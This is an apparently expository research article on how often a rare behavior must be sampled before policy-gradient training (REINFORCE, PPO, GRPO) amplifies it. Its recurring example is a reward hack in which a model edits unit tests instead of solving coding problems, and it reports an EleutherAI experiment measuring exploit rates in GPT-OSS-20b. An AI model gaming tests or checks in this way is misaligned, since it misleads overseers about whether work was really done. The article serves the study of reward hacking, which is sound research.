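# How Rarely a Behavior Can Be Sampled and Still Be Amplified by Policy-Gradient Training

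## How policy-gradient training reinforces behavior

Policy-gradient training is a family of reinforcement-learning methods in which a model produces outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a number, and parameter updates make the better-scoring outputs more probable. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining (the phase in which a model learns to predict text), often to improve their mathematics and programming. Unlike supervised learning, which uses a fixed set of examples, it trains on the model's own outputs. An output the model never produces is never scored, so no update strengthens it directly.

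Suppose a model trains on programming problems scored by automatic tests, and in 1 of every 10,000 attempts it edits the tests instead of solving the problem. The edit always earns full reward. Will training make it the model's usual behavior? A run of 100,000 attempts would contain about ten such edits, and the other 99,990 or so attempts would teach the model something else.

Researchers have come to this question for two reasons. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only "sharpens" them, raising the probability of answers they could already produce. They also worry, for safety reasons, that reward hacks (also called exploits), which earn the reward without doing the intended task, might come to dominate during training even if they almost never appear at the start.

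### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as math questions. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each prompt, and the rollouts for the same prompt in the same step form a group. A grader, which may be a program that checks the final answer or a second model that judges quality, then gives each rollout a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, given only at the end of the rollout. Such a reward gives no information about which of several thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) led to it.

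Next, the training code subtracts a baseline, usually the group's mean reward, from each reward to get the rollout's advantage. An optimizer then changes the parameters to make rollouts with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. The next step samples from the changed model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training with 64 rollouts per question and one update per round of sampling.

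When a training step makes a behavior slightly more likely, the behavior appears more often in the next step's samples and has more chances to be reinforced again. The same process gives a behavior fewer chances to recover once its probability falls.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The simplest method of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For one rollout $y$ to a prompt $x$, its update is

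$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability the model gives to the rollout, $r$ for the reward, $b$ for the baseline and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that raises the rollout's probability. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the reward exceeds the baseline and in the opposite direction if it falls short, by an amount proportional to the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that Williams's acronym, REINFORCE, describes the same product of a "nonnegative factor" (the learning rate), an "offset reinforcement" (reward minus baseline) and a "characteristic eligibility" (the gradient).

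Two features of the formula matter for rare behaviors. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum over its tokens, so every token receives the same push. If a rollout reasons about something irrelevant for 2,000 tokens and then edits the tests, the update strengthens all of it. The other feature appears when one averages the update over everything the model might write:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

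The expected policy gradient weights each rollout by its probability. For the same advantage, an exploit sampled once in 10,000 rollouts therefore gets 1/5,000 of the weight of a method the model uses half the time. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, because the baseline's contributions cancel across all possible rollouts. But it reduces the noise in each batch, which is considerable when every reward is either 0 or 1.

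### What PPO and GRPO add

Taking several gradient steps on the same batch makes better use of the samples but can move the model too far from the version that produced them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits this movement by clipping the objective. Once a rewarded token has become, for example, 20 percent more probable than it was at sampling time, further increases don't improve the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any restraint averaged −0.39. PPO usually also trains a value function, a network that predicts the remaining reward at each token and gives a finer-grained baseline than a simple mean.

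For language models, the value function takes a lot of compute and memory because it is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of rollouts as the baseline and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. It keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. In its original form, it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the advantage of a lone success.

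The table works through groups of eight rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1, leaving out that division.

| Group of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of an intended solution | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exploit, 7 failures | 0.125 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 1 exploit, 4 intended solutions, 3 failures | 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 1 exploit, 7 intended solutions | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
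| 4 intended solutions, 4 failures | 0.5 | – | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Training strongly reinforces the exploit on a hard prompt, where its reward stands out from the rest of the group, but gives it no advantage on an easy prompt, where every other sample also succeeds. The last row shows what nearly every group looks like when the exploit starts at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the model solves half the problems properly.

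Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, put the logic of such groups in general form. Take any feature of a rollout, such as a particular shortcut. Let a group of $G$ rollouts contain $n$ successes, with the feature present in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain the feature gives

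$$k^+\Big(1-\frac{n}{G}\Big) - k^-\,\frac{n}{G} \;=\; \frac{n(G-n)}{G}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

so GRPO strengthens whatever is more common among a group's successes than among its failures. For an exploit that always pays, $k^-$ is zero and the sum can never be negative. No group pushes directly against it. It can still lose ground, though, because probabilities sum to one: when groups without the exploit raise the intended solution, the extra probability has to come from somewhere.

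### Three conditions for a rare behavior to take over

*The behavior must be possible to sample.* In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact movie quotation. They had first fine-tuned some of the models against the quotation until its probability was close to zero. Those models never produced it during reinforcement learning, so they received no reward and learned nothing. The exception was a dense reward, which gave partial credit for text that resembled the quotation. Training could then move a model gradually toward an output that it would practically never have produced at the start. Many exploits earn no partial credit, since half an edit to a test file, for example, is usually not rewarded.

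*The run must sample the behavior often enough.* With reward only for the full quotation, Qwen2-7B (an open model with 7 billion parameters) started at a rate of about 3.5 percent and learned the behavior after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and failed to learn it. Both rates are far above 1 in 10,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting rate, because the models also differ in size and generation, and Qwen3-1.7B might have learned the behavior with more rollouts.

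Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, argue for counting successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one rollout shows the behavior and earns the reward for it. They trained small models from scratch to play a puzzle game, and runs near the boundary learned the new action either everywhere or not at all.

*A behavior's reinforcement must outweigh that of competing behaviors.* Otherwise, the behavior can become less likely even though it is rewarded, as happened in the puzzle game. A familiar tool opens an obstacle most of the time, but in some games it has stopped working and the player does better to switch after repeated failures. When the model switched very rarely at the start, training kept rewarding the familiar tool in all the games where it worked, and the probability of switching fell by between a quarter and a half.

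The exploit in the programming example is easier to reinforce because, unlike the switch, it earns reward on every problem. Its advantage shrinks as the model gets better at the task. If the intended solution succeeds in half of all rollouts, the exploit's advantage is about 0.5, and if it succeeds in 95 percent, the advantage is about 0.05.

Even a behavior that the run samples, and that pays, may fail to grow. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) challenges the common assumption that a model can learn any example that brings a positive reward. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.)

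### Rare, absent and excluded behaviors

A language model gives nonzero probability to every sequence of tokens. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) notes that even uniform random typing would produce a correct solution given astronomically many samples. In practice, though, drawing one particular fifteen-token phrase uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about $3\times10^{70}$ attempts. For practical purposes, a behavior is absent if it is too improbable to appear in any feasible run, and rare if it would appear in a large enough feasible run.

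A behavior that a model produces rarely is easy to mistake for one it never produces. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will show no success in 1,024 attempts about nine times out of ten. Much of the dispute over sharpening depends on measurements from limited numbers of attempts, typically pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when *k* was small, but that the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. The base model could already produce the solutions, but only at low rates, which is what sharpening predicts.

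Other experiments, however, suggest that training can expand what a model is able to sample. *KARL* (2026), a study of language-model agents, reports that training raised the best score among *k* attempts at every *k*. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a symbol-rewriting task whose rules they knew completely. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems even with 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, 16 attempts were enough to succeed reliably. If the true success rate before reinforcement learning had been 1 in 10,000 on every problem, there would still have been about a 1 in 26 chance of seeing no successes. The model first improved at single rewriting steps, and only after roughly 5,000 iterations did it begin to combine several steps into one. Rewarding simple behavior had brought complex behavior within reach, so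 a rate measured before training does not determine what the model will be able to sample halfway through. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes making accessible behaviors more reliable from expanding what the model can reach.

A behavior can also be missing because the sampler excludes it. Developers often use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 percent and discards the rest. An exploit that has to begin with a discarded token will never appear, however many rollouts are drawn, even if the model gives that token a probability of 1 percent. More rollouts will eventually produce a rare behavior, but an excluded one requires a different sampler setting. A behavior absent from the model usually has to be introduced another way first, such as by fine-tuning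 on examples of it.

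## Calculating how many rare successes a run will contain

If a behavior is rare but the sampler doesn't exclude it, one can calculate how often a run will produce it. Let $p$ be the starting rate, and suppose the run draws $n$ independent rollouts while $p$ stays the same. Each rollout misses the behavior with probability $1-p$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

where a success is a rollout that shows the behavior and earns the reward for it. The expected number of successes is $np$, and the first one takes $1/p$ rollouts on average. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, use these formulas to compare ways of spending a sampling budget on hard mathematics problems.

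At a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each has 51,200 rollouts and an expected 5.1 successes. The chance of at least one success is $1-0.9999^{51{,}200}$, or 99.4 percent. About one step in 40 contains a success. About 1 run in 27 would contain no more than one success, and about as many would contain ten or more.

The calculation is accurate only if $p$ stays constant. On average, the first success comes around step 40, after dozens of updates that reinforce other behaviors. If those updates halved the behavior's probability every 20 steps, the expected number of successes would drop from 5.1 to 0.75, and the chance of seeing any would drop to 53 percent. Accounting for a changing probability requires simulating the whole run, which a later section covers.

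### Does group size matter?

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so the number of groups that contain a success matters as well as the total number of successes. A run of $n$ rollouts with $G$ per group has $n/G$ groups, and each contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. When $pG$ is small, that probability is close to $pG$, so the expected number of groups with a success is about $np$ whatever the group size. The table gives the exact values for the same 51,200 rollouts at two starting rates.

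| Rollouts per group | Groups in the run | Successful groups, rate 1 in 10,000 | Successful groups, rate 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,800 | 5.12 | 504 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 5.12 | 475 |
| 256 | 200 | 5.06 | 185 |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the way the rollouts are divided into groups has almost no effect on how many groups contain a success. At 1 in 100, a group of 256 contains 2.6 successes on average, so successes often share a group, and the number of groups with at least one success falls well below the 512 expected successes.

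But a successful group doesn't always produce an update, because an exploit has no advantage if the rest of its group also succeeds. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group has mixed rewards as $1-(1-s)^G-s^G$, where $s$ is the fraction of rollouts that earn the reward by any method. If a model solves 95 percent of its problems properly, the other rollouts in an exploit's group all succeed 86 percent of the time in groups of 4 and 46 percent of the time in groups of 16. Of the five successful groups in the example, about 0.7 would reinforce the exploit with groups of 4, about 2.7 with groups of 16, and practically all with groups of 256.

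### The same average rate on a few prompts

Real exploits occur at different rates on different prompts, since a loophole may exist in only a few of the test suites. If rollout $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one success is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate the risk that a deployed model misbehaves at least once over many queries.

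Suppose that the exploit is possible on only 1 percent of prompts and that the model finds it there once in 100 attempts. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, and the run still has 5.1 expected successes. If each group gets a random prompt, the results are:

| Rollouts per group | Expected successful groups | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.04 | 99.4% |
| 16 | 4.75 | 99.1% |
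| 256 | 1.85 | 84.4% |

Groups of 256 do worse because the run then covers only 200 prompts, with a 13 percent chance that none has the loophole. In a more extreme case, an exploit works half the time on 1 prompt in 5,000. With groups of 16, the run covers 3,200 prompts and has a 53 percent chance of missing every vulnerable one. If it includes one, that prompt's group will contain about eight exploits. So two runs with the same average rate can have very different chances of amplifying the exploit, and a developer who knows only the average can't tell which case applies.

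Liao and colleagues trained three models on ordinary mathematics problems with GRPO and counted the prompts that never yielded a correct rollout and so contributed nothing to training. The share was 40.2 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, 10.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 percent for Qwen3-4B. Their main setup used 15,000 prompts and 500 steps of 128 prompts each, with eight rollouts per prompt (four for Qwen3-4B), so a typical prompt got about 34 attempts over the whole run (17 for Qwen3-4B).

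Liao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 prompts that had never yielded a correct answer in an earlier run, raising rollouts per prompt to 32. Performance worsened during training, which they attribute to overfitting on the few prompts the model could solve.

### From a success to a reliable gradient

REINFORCE strengthens every token of a successful rollout, so a single success mostly reinforces incidental text. Over several successes, the reinforcement of features the rollouts share adds up, while the effects on incidental text tend to average out.

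Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, derive a limit on how informative one rollout can be. Pick any direction in parameter space and let $Z$ be one rollout's contribution to the gradient along it, which is the reward times the slope of the log-probability. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the size of the mean of $Z$ divided by its root mean square. If only a fraction $p$ of rollouts earn any reward, then $Z$ is zero for all the rest. Writing $m_1$ for the mean of $Z$ among the successes and $m_2$ for the mean of $Z^2$ among them,

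$$\text{SNR} = \frac{p\,|m_1|}{\sqrt{p\,m_2}} = \sqrt{p}\cdot\frac{|m_1|}{\sqrt{m_2}} \le \sqrt{p}$$

The inequality holds because a mean is never larger than the root mean square. At a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio for one rollout is at most 0.01. Averaging over $N$ rollouts multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, so getting even the sign of one gradient component right takes on the order of $1/p$ rollouts, or 10,000. The number of rollouts needed also grows with $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of getting the sign wrong. In the example run, the ratio is at most 0.16 for one step of 256 rollouts and about 2.3 for all 51,200 rollouts together.

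The derivation assumes that the model doesn't change while the rollouts accumulate, that there is no baseline, and that only the rare behavior earns reward. In the programming example, ordinary solutions also earn reward, so the limit applies to the exploits' share of the gradient. The ordinary solutions also add more noise.

$1/p$ is the number of rollouts needed to estimate the gradient reliably, but I would not treat it as a threshold for learning, because an unreliable estimate can still point the right way. One lucky update raises the probability of success, so the next success tends to come sooner than a calculation that assumes a fixed model would predict. Five successes are also few compared with the threshold of about 35 successful groups found in controlled experiments, covered later.

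Song and colleagues' own results show that a low starting success rate doesn't by itself determine how much a model improves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of puzzle. The untrained model did worst on Binary Matrix, with 0.1 percent accuracy. Ordinary GRPO raised that to 12.5 percent, while GRPO with a second attempt after a written critique raised it to 95 percent, even though the model got only one attempt in the test. On the other two puzzles, where accuracy started at 3.4 and 5.8 percent, both forms of GRPO ended between 35 and 39 percent. How training uses the successes evidently matters a great deal too, at least over this range of starting rates.

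### Coverage theory

Theorists have asked a more general question: could a cleverer algorithm get around the need to sample the behavior? They describe the starting model by its coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to the responses that a well-trained model would produce. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient

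$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^\star$ is the best policy under a reward that includes a penalty, of weight $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model before hitting a high reward by chance. If the best policy always gives a response that the starting model gives once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is 10,000.

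They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that can reach the model only by sampling from it needs a number of samples at least on the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

with $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward difference. (The result is for a simplified class of policies, and the exception is an algorithm that scores a large fraction of all possible responses.) Their proof hides one good response on a single prompt. The algorithm can search through parameter settings until one of them happens to favor the hidden response, which takes exponentially long, or it can draw about $C_{\text{cov}}$ responses from the starting model and wait.

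The minimum includes the second term because a strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to where it started. If the exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the starting rate is 1 in 10,000, the best policy uses the exploit more than half the time only if $\beta$ is below about 0.11. With a larger $\beta$, more sampling wouldn't raise the best policy's rate above half. Liao and colleagues, among others, set the penalty to zero, which removes this limit.

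Foster and colleagues distinguish between the number of responses an algorithm must sample and the number it must score. An algorithm that explores deliberately can succeed with few reward queries even when coverage is poor, but it still needs many samples. They argue that PPO and similar methods, which rely on sampling good responses by chance, also need many scored responses. The proof covers the worst case, where nothing guides the model toward the hidden response. An exploit that resembles something the model already does often may be easier to reach.

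Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the single coefficient with a profile. For a target policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$,

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

The profile at $N$ is the share of the target's responses that the model underweights by a factor of $N$ or more. It distinguishes the two cases in the worked example. Suppose the target policy always gives one particular exploit. If the model gives it once in 10,000 attempts on every prompt, the profile is 1 up to $N=10{,}000$ and 0 beyond that, so with enough sampling the exploit will appear on every prompt. If the model gives it once in 100 attempts on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest, the profile drops to 0.99 just past $N=100$ and stays there however large $N$ gets.

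Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best one. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the usual measure of fit to the training data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. A model that predicts text better therefore does not always sample a given rare behavior more often.

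### Estimating a rate too small to observe

The calculations so far assume that $p$ is known. We can estimate it by sampling the starting model and counting successes. With $k$ successes, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so getting it down to about 30 percent requires ten successes. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes 100,000 rollouts, about twice as many as in the whole example run.

Often the sample contains no successes, so it gives only an upper bound on the rate. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives a 95 percent upper bound of about $3/n$. After 1,000 rollouts with no exploit, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, and at that rate the example run would contain about 150 exploits. Similarly, some prompts in Liao and colleagues' runs never yielded a success. After 34 failures in a row, the bound is still about 8 percent, although the rate was presumably changing as the model trained.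 Lowering the upper bound on the chance of even one exploit in a run to 5 percent takes about 60 times as many exploit-free rollouts as the run contains, or roughly 3 million for the example.

Extrapolating from the prompts where the behavior is most likely takes less compute. Jones and colleagues give each query an elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behavior. For a specific piece of text, one can compute this from the model's token probabilities without sampling the text. They transform each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000.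 The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time.

The fit depends on only ten points, so a different evaluation set can change the forecast a lot. An exploit is also harder to forecast than a fixed phrase, because thousands of different programs may exploit the same loophole, and the probability of any one program doesn't include the others.

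Importance sampling draws from a second distribution that produces the behavior more often, then weights each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses this method for inputs that lead a model to output a particular rare token. The estimate is correct on average if the second distribution can produce everything the original can. But with a limited number of samples, it is usually too low when the second distribution seldom produces the original model's most likely route to the behavior.

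### EleutherAI's test of importance sampling

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested the method on reward hacks in programming. Each problem had a checker deliberately left open to one type of exploit and a hint with enough information to carry it out. A second, secure checker identified solutions that passed only by using the exploit. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of some exploit types and saved checkpoints during training. It then tested the checkpoints on exploit types that the training had left out. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the exploit rate could rise without the model ever sampling an exploit.

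To get the second distribution, EleutherAI trained a copy of the model, the donor, on exploitative solutions with the reasoning removed. The donor then wrote its own reasoning, which tended to lean toward exploits. The researchers took the first few words of that reasoning and let the model under study continue from there. With $z_i$ the opening words in attempt $i$, and $E_i$ equal to 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimate for one problem is

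$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{P_{\text{model}}(z_i)}{P_{\text{donor}}(z_i)}$$

For comparison, they measured the true rate by brute force, with 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints and three at the late ones. The last column below is the measured rate divided by the estimate. (EleutherAI's own ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 are off by a factor of ten from the rates it lists.)

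| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | 97,000 |
| 6 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ | 60 |
| 15 | $5.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.5\times10^{-3}$ | 90,000 |
| 25 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-2}$ | 35 |
| 44 | $1.2\times10^{-2}$ | $6.6\times10^{-2}$ | 5.5 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
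| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Over the first three checkpoints, the estimates were roughly two to five orders of magnitude below the measured rates. They came close only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and the last three are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain by a factor of several because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but the estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 100,000. For a run of 51,200 rollouts, the estimate at checkpoint 1 gives an expected 0.00015 exploits, and the measured rate gives 15.

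EleutherAI traced the failure to the reasoning before the early exploits, which it searched for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words in three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5 percent of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7 percent of the 192 at checkpoint 44. The first exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. The donor's openings pointed to an exploit from the first words, and the model under study was very unlikely to write them. At checkpoint 1, the average log-probability of a five-word opening was −15.8, or about 1 in 7 million. The estimate therefore measured the rate of deliberate-looking exploits and missed the accidental ones, which were far more common.

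Four exploit types never appeared in the brute-force samples before checkpoint 25, so the earlier estimates for them can't be checked against those samples. The estimates fell 800-fold while the model was training on exploits, from $7.4\times10^{-5}$ at checkpoint 6 to $9.0\times10^{-8}$ at checkpoint 15. This drop is probably noise.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The slope over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit type later passed a 10 percent rate from the ten in which it did not. The slope over the first two ranked a case that later passed 10 percent above one that didn't in about 90 percent of pairings. The test was easy, because eight of the ten cases that did not pass 10 percent came from models that EleutherAI had trained on other data, and only two came from the model trained on exploits. EleutherAI did not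 try the method on a reinforcement-learning run.

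## Theory of how fast a rewarded rare behavior grows

The counts in the previous section are for a fixed behavior rate, but every update changes that rate. Theorists study this change in a simplified problem called a bandit, which has one prompt, a fixed list of possible actions and a reward for each. The model stores one number, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Much of the theory assumes exact gradients, meaning that each update averages over all possible actions instead of a sample. Growth then depends only on the rewards, the learning rate and the starting probabilities.

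### Two actions

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the update to the logit of action $a$ as

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-V\big), \qquad V=\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(a)$ the action's probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $V$ the mean reward that the model currently earns. As in the averaged REINFORCE update, the factor $\pi(a)$ means that a rare action gets a small push however well it pays.

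Suppose there are only two actions, the exploit with probability $p$ and everything else with probability $1-p$, and the exploit earns $\Delta$ more. The exploit's reward is then $(1-p)\Delta$ above the mean. Each update raises its logit by $\eta\Delta p(1-p)$ and lowers the other logit by the same amount, so the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equal the difference between the two logits, rise by $2\eta\Delta p(1-p)$. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives the growth law

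$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

with $t$ counting updates. Integrating from a starting rate $p_0$ up to one half gives the waiting time

$$T = \frac{1}{2\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

For a rare behavior, the $1/p_0$ term is much larger than the others. At a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, the wait is about $5{,}000/(\eta\Delta)$ updates.

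The behavior is still rare for nearly all of that time. Half of the time passes while its rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and 90 percent has passed when the rate reaches 1 in 1,000. The rise from 1 percent to 50 percent takes only the last 1 percent of the time. A plot of the exploit's rate during such a run would show a flat line and then a sudden jump, although the same equation governs both.

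*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) has a related result for models that learn from logged data. It constructs a problem in which softmax gradient ascent needs a number of iterations at least proportional to the number of actions to leave a poor region. If all actions start with equal probability $p$, this is the same $1/p$ scaling.

### Growth at a constant rate

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, not its parameters. For a softmax over separate logits, this cancels the factor $\pi(a)$ in the gradient. In the two-action problem, the log-odds then rise by $\eta\Delta$ per update, whatever $p$ is. Going from 1 in 10,000 to even odds raises the log-odds by $\ln 9{,}999 \approx 9.2$, which takes about $9.2/(\eta\Delta)$ updates.

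| Starting rate | Ordinary gradient: updates to reach one half, times $\eta\Delta$ | Natural gradient: updates to reach one half, times $\eta\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,009 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,013 | 13.8 |

Making the behavior 100 times rarer multiplies the training time needed to amplify it by about 100 under the ordinary gradient and by 1.5 under the natural gradient. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the natural gradient converges to the best policy at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of actions.

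The ordinary policy-gradient rule is also slow to reverse earlier training. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) proves that if $n$ updates favor one of two actions and the rewards are then swapped, the rule needs more than $n$ updates to return to its starting point. So if earlier training made an exploit rare by rewarding something else, bringing it back takes at least as many updates. The paper also studies a rule that pushes directly toward whichever action currently has the highest estimated reward. After 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, that rule needs at most 55 to undo them. But it requires a reward estimate for every action, and the paper lists it as incompatible with sampled updates.

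### Why a large network follows neither law exactly

A language model produces an exploit through a series of token choices rather than a single "use the exploit" logit, and the parameters behind those choices also produce every other rollout. Suppose an exploit requires two independent choices, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and only the full sequence earns reward. Its starting rate is 1 in 10,000, as before, but each update now acts on both choices. The wait is about $2{,}600/(\eta\Delta)$, roughly half the wait under the two-action law. In general, splitting the rarity over $k$ unlikely choices makes early growth about $k$ times faster, but the wait still scales with $1/p$.

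Growth also depends on the optimizer. Developers usually train large networks with Adam, which divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the exploit were the only source of gradient, this division would cancel the factor $p$, and growth would look more like the constant-rate law. In a real run, other rollouts and sampling noise largely set the typical size, so the exploit's effect on each update probably stays closer to proportional to its rate. The real growth curve could therefore lie anywhere between the two laws, and only measurements can show where. Finite groups and advantage normalization also change the size of that effect.

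### What the exploit has to beat

If honest attempts succeed with probability $s$ and the exploit always earns 1, the gap in the growth law is $\Delta = 1-s$, so the exploit has a smaller advantage on easy prompts, where $s$ is higher.

Suppose half the prompts in a run are easy, with 95 percent honest success, and half are hard, with 5 percent. The exploit starts at a rate of 1 in 10,000 on both, and the learning rate is 1. If the model learned a separate exploit rate for each kind of prompt, the rate would reach one half after about 5,300 updates on the hard prompts and about 100,000 on the easy ones. If it learned one rate for both, 95 percent of the initial push toward the exploit would come from the hard prompts. The average reward gap would be 0.5, and the exploit rate would reach one half after about 10,000 updates. With the hard prompts removed, it would take ten times as long, even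 though the loophole would remain.

This calculation treats all honest attempts as a single action with a fixed success rate, which is reasonable when the model has stopped improving at the task. While it is still improving, training also reinforces the honest solutions, and they can crowd out the exploit. To see how, split the alternatives into an honest solution that earns 1 and a failure that earns 0. The exploit and the honest solution now have the same advantage, $1-V$, and the update formula gives

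$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{honest}}} = \eta\,(1-V)\,(p_{\text{exploit}}-p_{\text{honest}})$$

Between an exploit and the honest solution, the more common one grows faster, so the ratio between them widens. If the exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 and the honest solution at 50 percent, the exploit falls to about 1 in 23,000 by the time the model solves 95 percent of attempts honestly. With exact gradients, it would never overtake the honest solution. On a prompt so hard that the honest solution starts at 1 in 100,000, the same exploit starts out more common and ends up dominating.

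Most real prompts fall between these two theoretical models. A policy doesn't always learn to solve a hard problem from a few successful attempts, and when it doesn't, its continued failures keep the exploit's advantage large. An exploit may also work the same way on thousands of prompts, while each honest solution is specific to its problem.

### When a mediocre action grows first

With exact gradients, the probability of the better of two actions never falls, but Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that with three or more actions, one softmax update can lower the best action's probability. They also show that when that probability is near zero, an update can easily raise a worse action's probability by more than the best action's.

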